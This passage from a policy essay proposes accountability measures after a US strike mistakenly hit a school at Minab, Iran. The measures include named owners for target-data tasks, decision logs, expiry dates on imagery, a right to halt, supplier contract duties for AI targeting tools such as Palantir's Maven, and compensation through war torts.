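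Judges can order the government to produce evidence, but they usually defer to the government on national security. The state-secrets privilege can also end a lawsuit before anyone examines the strike. A special court reviews secret applications for foreign intelligence surveillance, but no comparable court reviews targeting, and one would be hard to run during a fast-moving war. Judges could more easily examine a strike afterward, when a delay of a few weeks would not cause any deaths.

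All of these reviewers also need technical help with an AI system that its own users can't explain. Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an independent oversight board with access to secrets. Patel supports the board but asks how reporting rules written for single events, such as a covert operation, would apply to software that runs all day. She also suggested publishing summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that agencies had to keep under a 2024 presidential memorandum. The administration has since revoked the memorandum.

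Review by people with security clearances makes officials explain themselves to someone, which is useful even if the public learns nothing. But voters and victims then have to trust that the reviewers asked the right questions. Patel points to a way to give them something to check. Congress required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some secret programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. An inspector general could likewise publish who had which task at Minab, what each person knew and what the inspector general concluded, leaving out the names of junior staff and the details of sensors.

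## Ways to assign responsibility before a failure

An inspector general can report who had which task at Minab only if someone assigned the tasks beforehand. Nobody seems to have clearly assigned the job of noticing stale information.

It is also fairer to judge people on choices they made when they had time to think. Devitt quotes a 2013 UK Supreme Court ruling on claims over British soldiers killed in Iraq. The court said it would be easier to find fault with decisions about training and equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than with decisions made in the field. The case concerned what an army owes its own soldiers, but the point about time also applies to a target record that stays wrong for nine years.

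### One owner for each task

Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. People lower down need all three as well. The analyst who recognized the school in 2019 had no authority, as far as anyone has reported, to correct the record or hold back the target.

The table applies this principle to five tasks. It is a suggestion based on US doctrine and the reported failures at Minab, not an existing rule.

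| Task | Named owner | Authority the owner needs | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a record current | An officer at the responsible producer, for a defined region | Order new images, correct the record, suspend it from use in targeting | Date and source of the newest image examined, and the answer to each change request |
| Detecting conflicts between sources | A data officer at the command that uses the targeting software | Have databases connected, hold any target with an unresolved conflict | Sources compared, conflicts found, and who resolved each one |
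| Reviewing | The person who signs the target folder | Consult a source outside the record, refuse the target | What the reviewer opened and why the site passed |
| Approving | The officer who puts the site on the strike list | Remove or postpone the target | Warnings on the screen and the reason for overriding any of them |
| Setting the pace | The commander who fixes the length of the list and the deadline | Shorten the list or delay the attack | Number of targets, reviewers and hours available, and any objections |

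Detecting conflicts was the task most clearly left unassigned at Minab. A data officer responsible for it would have had to ask why analysts could write remarks in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

The commander may not be the only one who controls the pace. Before the attack on Iran, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault. A commander who can't change the date can still shorten the target list. If the president sets both the date and the length of the list, the president is responsible for the pace and should have to explain it.

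The single owner must explain what happened, but the explanation may show that other people were at fault. Owners also change posts while their records stay in use, so each owner should sign a handover that lists the overdue entries. Several people would probably have held the first post in the table while the Minab entry was wrong, and the handovers would show what each of them knew.

### Decision logs

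A *decision log* is a record, made at the time, of what a person saw, checked and decided. Software can save most of this automatically, including any warnings and the age of the record and image on the screen, but the person has to add the reasons. One line may be enough for a routine target, but an officer who overrides a warning should have to explain why the strike can't wait for a check.

CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency". If an officer had been required to enter that reason beside each old record, under their own name, they might have held some sites back. They might also have pasted the same sentence into 100 entries, but that would at least be evidence that nobody had considered the sites individually.

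Logs could also settle disputes about what the software did. In April, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) said it appeared increasingly certain that Claude had identified the school as a target. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry in September did not say this. A saved copy of the recommendation would show which function, if any, had moved the school up the list.

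Palantir already advertises something similar. Devitt describes a 2023 video in which the company promotes its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which adds language models to military software, and promises a "secure digital record of operations". She objects that the video and the accompanying documents don't explain how users can verify the model's answers. If users can't verify an answer, a log of it shows only that someone accepted it.

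### Expiry dates on target data

Information about a site could have an *expiry date*, after which the site would come off the strike list until someone had examined a new source. US commands already set age limits, but according to CNN's sources, senior officers could approve a site despite a warning that its information was old. An expiry date should allow no such exception for a fixed building that analysts are free to photograph.

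A strict five-year limit on the age of imagery would have blocked the Minab strike until someone found a more recent picture than the seven-year-old imagery described in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The reviewer would still have had to recognize the school, but its painted yard and soccer pitch would have made that fairly easy.

A database entry's age should be counted from the date of the newest outside source that someone examined, such as a photograph, and not from the last time someone opened or edited the file. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database. If each review had reset the entry's age, the false entry would have looked up to date.

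Shorter limits require more analysts. For a command with 6,000 fixed sites, a five-year limit requires 1,200 checks a year, and a one-year limit requires 6,000. If the command applies the one-year limit only to the 1,500 sites in towns and the five-year limit to the rest, it needs 2,400 checks a year. That seems a sensible compromise, because a barracks in a town is more likely than a missile silo in the desert to become a school. Even a one-year limit would miss a school that opened last month, so planners would still need a recent image before a strike.

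### The right to halt

A right to halt lets a person stop a target from going forward until someone resolves a stated problem. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four definitions of meaningful human control, three of which require that someone be able to intervene. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 countries use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. He would instead call control meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes.

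His objection is reasonable for a gun that must shoot down a mortar shell within seconds. It is much weaker for a building that planners put on a list days in advance, because the technology allows them to wait.

At Minab, the 2019 analyst most needed the right to place a hold. A data change request leaves a site available as a target until the record's owner acts, whereas a hold would have blocked the site in the meantime. A hold in the unlinked tool would have been as useless as the analyst's remarks, so it would have had to appear in the target database itself.

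To limit mistaken holds, analysts should have to cite a source, and the record's owner should have to answer within a fixed time. A commander could override a hold in writing.

### Devitt's questions and risk scorecard

Assigning a task on paper doesn't show that people understand it. Devitt proposes checking whether they do with the *critical decision method*, an interview technique in which researchers take people back through a decision step by step. She adds questions about whether the people interviewed felt responsible, felt free to apply their own judgment, and had the skill and knowledge to decide. Researchers would also ask how they worked out "who or what system was responsible" at each point.

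If researchers had asked Centcom staff that last question after an exercise, some would probably have answered that Maven was responsible for catching stale records. Someone could then have corrected them or asked Palantir to build the check.

Interview answers show how responsible people feel, which may differ from what they did or deserve. A reviewer can feel fully responsible without having checked anything. Devitt says researchers still need to learn how outside judges decide who was responsible. Interviewers should also speak to the people who keep the records, since operators can't describe a mistake that another agency made years earlier.

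Devitt's second tool is a risk scorecard adapted from one developed for SafeWork NSW, an Australian workplace safety regulator. The original groups the risks of AI at work under human condition, worker safety and oversight, and covers a system from the first idea through development to use. She adds military examples. A targeting tool may be right so often that staff stop checking it. A commander may take a program designed to spot passing civilians and use it to target everyone in the area. Staff may also have no way to verify a recommendation before they send it up the chain of command.

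The reports from Minab match at least two of the scorecard's risks, overreliance on the system and too little attention to how several data sources fit together. But the regulator designed the scorecard to protect workers, so a military version would have to give more weight to the people near a target. Devitt presents both tools as proposals and reports no trial of either in a targeting headquarters. A force could test both tools by planting outdated records in an exercise and checking whether the answers and scores predict who misses the records.

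### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions search for facts that would disqualify the target and for errors that human reviewers may have missed, and that they had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors the functions miss or how often they raise false alarms.

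The idea was not new. Devitt cites a 2023 study by Larry Lewis, published with the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US military. Lewis drew on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified four ways AI could help prevent such harm. One was to compare an earlier estimate of civilian harm with new images taken closer to the attack. Both Palantir and the Pentagon could therefore have thought of a similar check before Minab.

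False alarms could undo much of the benefit of a software check. Devitt writes that before the 2018 Uber crash, the company had turned down the car's safety settings, partly because alerts were so frequent that test drivers had learned to ignore them. A very good check can also lead reviewers to stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose 20 records are stale, reviewers would find half of them on their own, and software finds 70 percent. Three stale records would remain if the reviewers kept looking independently, but six would remain if they relied on the software alone.

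A supplier that offers such a check seems to take on a moral duty, though it may not take on other kinds. A company that invites people to rely on its check should make it work reasonably well and tell them what the check can't find.

Similarly, under an old rule of American law, someone who had no duty to protect others may acquire one by taking on the job and leading people to rely on it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in 1955 in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States*, after a tugboat ran aground near a lighthouse that had gone dark. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it had failed.

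By analogy, Palantir would not have to catch every stale record, but it would have to build the check carefully and warn users if an update disabled it. A court might not extend the rule to targeting software, and even if one did, the legal defenses for military suppliers could defeat a claim. The rule could discourage companies from offering checks. A contract that states exactly what each check covers would reduce that risk.

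### Contract terms that match what users expect

The supplier should provide a list of what the system does not check. Before the strike, Maven's list might have included the line "This system does not verify that a site's function is current." The line should appear on the screen beside the target as well as in the contract. The supplier should revise the list with each software update.

The supplier and the military should also have a duty to warn each other. If the supplier's employees notice that users rely on a check that doesn't exist, the supplier should have to tell a named officer within days. If the software contributes to a serious error, the military should have to tell the supplier, leaving out details where necessary. This duty would go further than the warning suppliers must give to keep their immunity, because it would continue after delivery and apply to both sides.

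Joint testing should cover the staff as well as the software. DiNapoli notes that the Pentagon already requires integrated testing "at the earliest opportunity", and that soldiers spent more than 20,000 hours testing a new rifle and machine gun and their ammunition. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover a program that only nominates targets, so the contract for such a program could require a test in which real users work through files with planted errors, including outdated records.

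DiNapoli thinks that people can control a system by designing and testing it, operating it or supervising it, and that less control at one stage calls for more at another. This works for a program whose behavior testers can measure, but not for a record that goes out of date after the test.

Investigators need access to the logs, the software version and the supplier's engineers. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, calls for suppliers and armed forces to disclose how their algorithms worked whenever officials review a strike. It also proposes independent investigators with binding access, as in civil aviation. The aviation model would need changes, because the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. Under that rule, Iran would have led the investigation of the Minab strike, and the United States would not have given it the targeting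 files. A contract with the supplier can secure access for American investigators without a treaty.

### War torts

All these measures are meant to make clear who was responsible. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof focuses instead on compensating victims. In *War Torts* (2022), she argues that the law of war has a built-in accountability gap. Courts can punish people for war crimes, and states owe reparations for unlawful acts, but no one has to pay for lawful attacks that unintentionally harm civilians. She proposes an international system of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

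Under the simplest form of strict state liability, a family would have to prove only that the state's attack caused the harm, not that anyone was at fault. The Minab families could use missile fragments and death records as evidence, and would not need to find out who saw a warning. They would receive the same payment whether the planners had been reckless or had made a reasonable mistake.

*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) lists the institutions states could use to handle war tort claims: an international tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund, domestic courts or a combination. States would still have to decide who can claim, how serious the harm must be, what counts as proof and which defenses to allow. They already create special bodies for particular conflicts, such as the commission proposed for Ukraine, but Crootof objects that these help only specific and politically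 popular groups of victims.

Responsible Statecraft proposes a treaty on liability for harm caused by AI, but it would help fewer people than Crootof's plan. The Minab families would have to prove that AI caused the deaths, which would be difficult because the main error was an outdated database entry. Under Crootof's plan, it would not matter whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Payment could also encourage prevention. Suppose a state had to pay $500,000 for each civilian it killed. At that rate, the Minab strike would have cost at least $75 million. If rechecking a site cost $2,000, rechecking 1,000 sites would cost $2 million and would save money if it prevented more than four deaths. But this works only if the people who set the pace bear the cost. If the money came from the general treasury, a commander could keep skipping checks at no cost to the command.

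The main drawback of compensation without proof of fault is that nobody has to find out what went wrong. A state could pay promptly, keep its records secret and leave the same people in charge of the same database. A rich government might come to treat civilian deaths as an ordinary cost of war. It would also have a financial reason to dispute the number of deaths, and American counts are already far lower than those of outside monitors.

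Crootof intends war torts to work alongside prosecution for war crimes, much as a drunk driver can both go to prison and owe compensation. To keep payment from replacing punishment, the rules should state that accepting money doesn't end an investigation or require a family to stay silent. The larger obstacle is that powerful states would have to agree. According to Responsible Statecraft, a UN-backed group on autonomous weapons has met since 2014 without producing a binding agreement.

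### Lost speed, new scapegoats and secret logs

If an officer takes two minutes to write a reason for each target, 1,000 targets require about 33 hours of work, or 100 minutes for each member of a team of 20. Armed forces have time for this before planned strikes, but not always when a launcher is about to fire. For urgent targets, the software could automatically save what is on the officer's screen, and the officer could add the reasons afterward.

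Küsters and Conradie take seriously the worry that such limits would disadvantage Western states while their enemies ignored them. They therefore want international commitments that other countries can verify. But an armed force also benefits from choosing correct targets, whatever its enemy does. The two Tomahawks that hit the school, for example, could have hit something of military value.

Assigning responsibility on paper can also create scapegoats. A database officer with 5,000 records and enough staff to check only 1,000 can easily be blamed for mistakes they have little power to prevent. The officer should be able to report the shortage in writing, and the superior should then have to supply more staff, remove the unchecked sites or sign a statement accepting the risk. If the superior signs and one of those sites turns out to be a school, the document protects the officer who gave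 the warning. An officer who knew of the shortage and didn't report it would have a weaker excuse.

Outsiders may never read any of these logs, given that the Pentagon still hasn't released even its findings on Minab. A secret log is useful only if inspectors or judges can obtain it and nobody can change it unnoticed first. A known technique for detecting tampering uses a short code calculated from the file, which changes if even one character does. The military could give that code to a court or an inspector general on the day of a strike without revealing the log's contents, and inspectors could later recalculate it to check for changes. A matching code would not prove that the original entries were honest or complete, so inspectors would still have to compare them with satellite images, messages and witnesses' memories.
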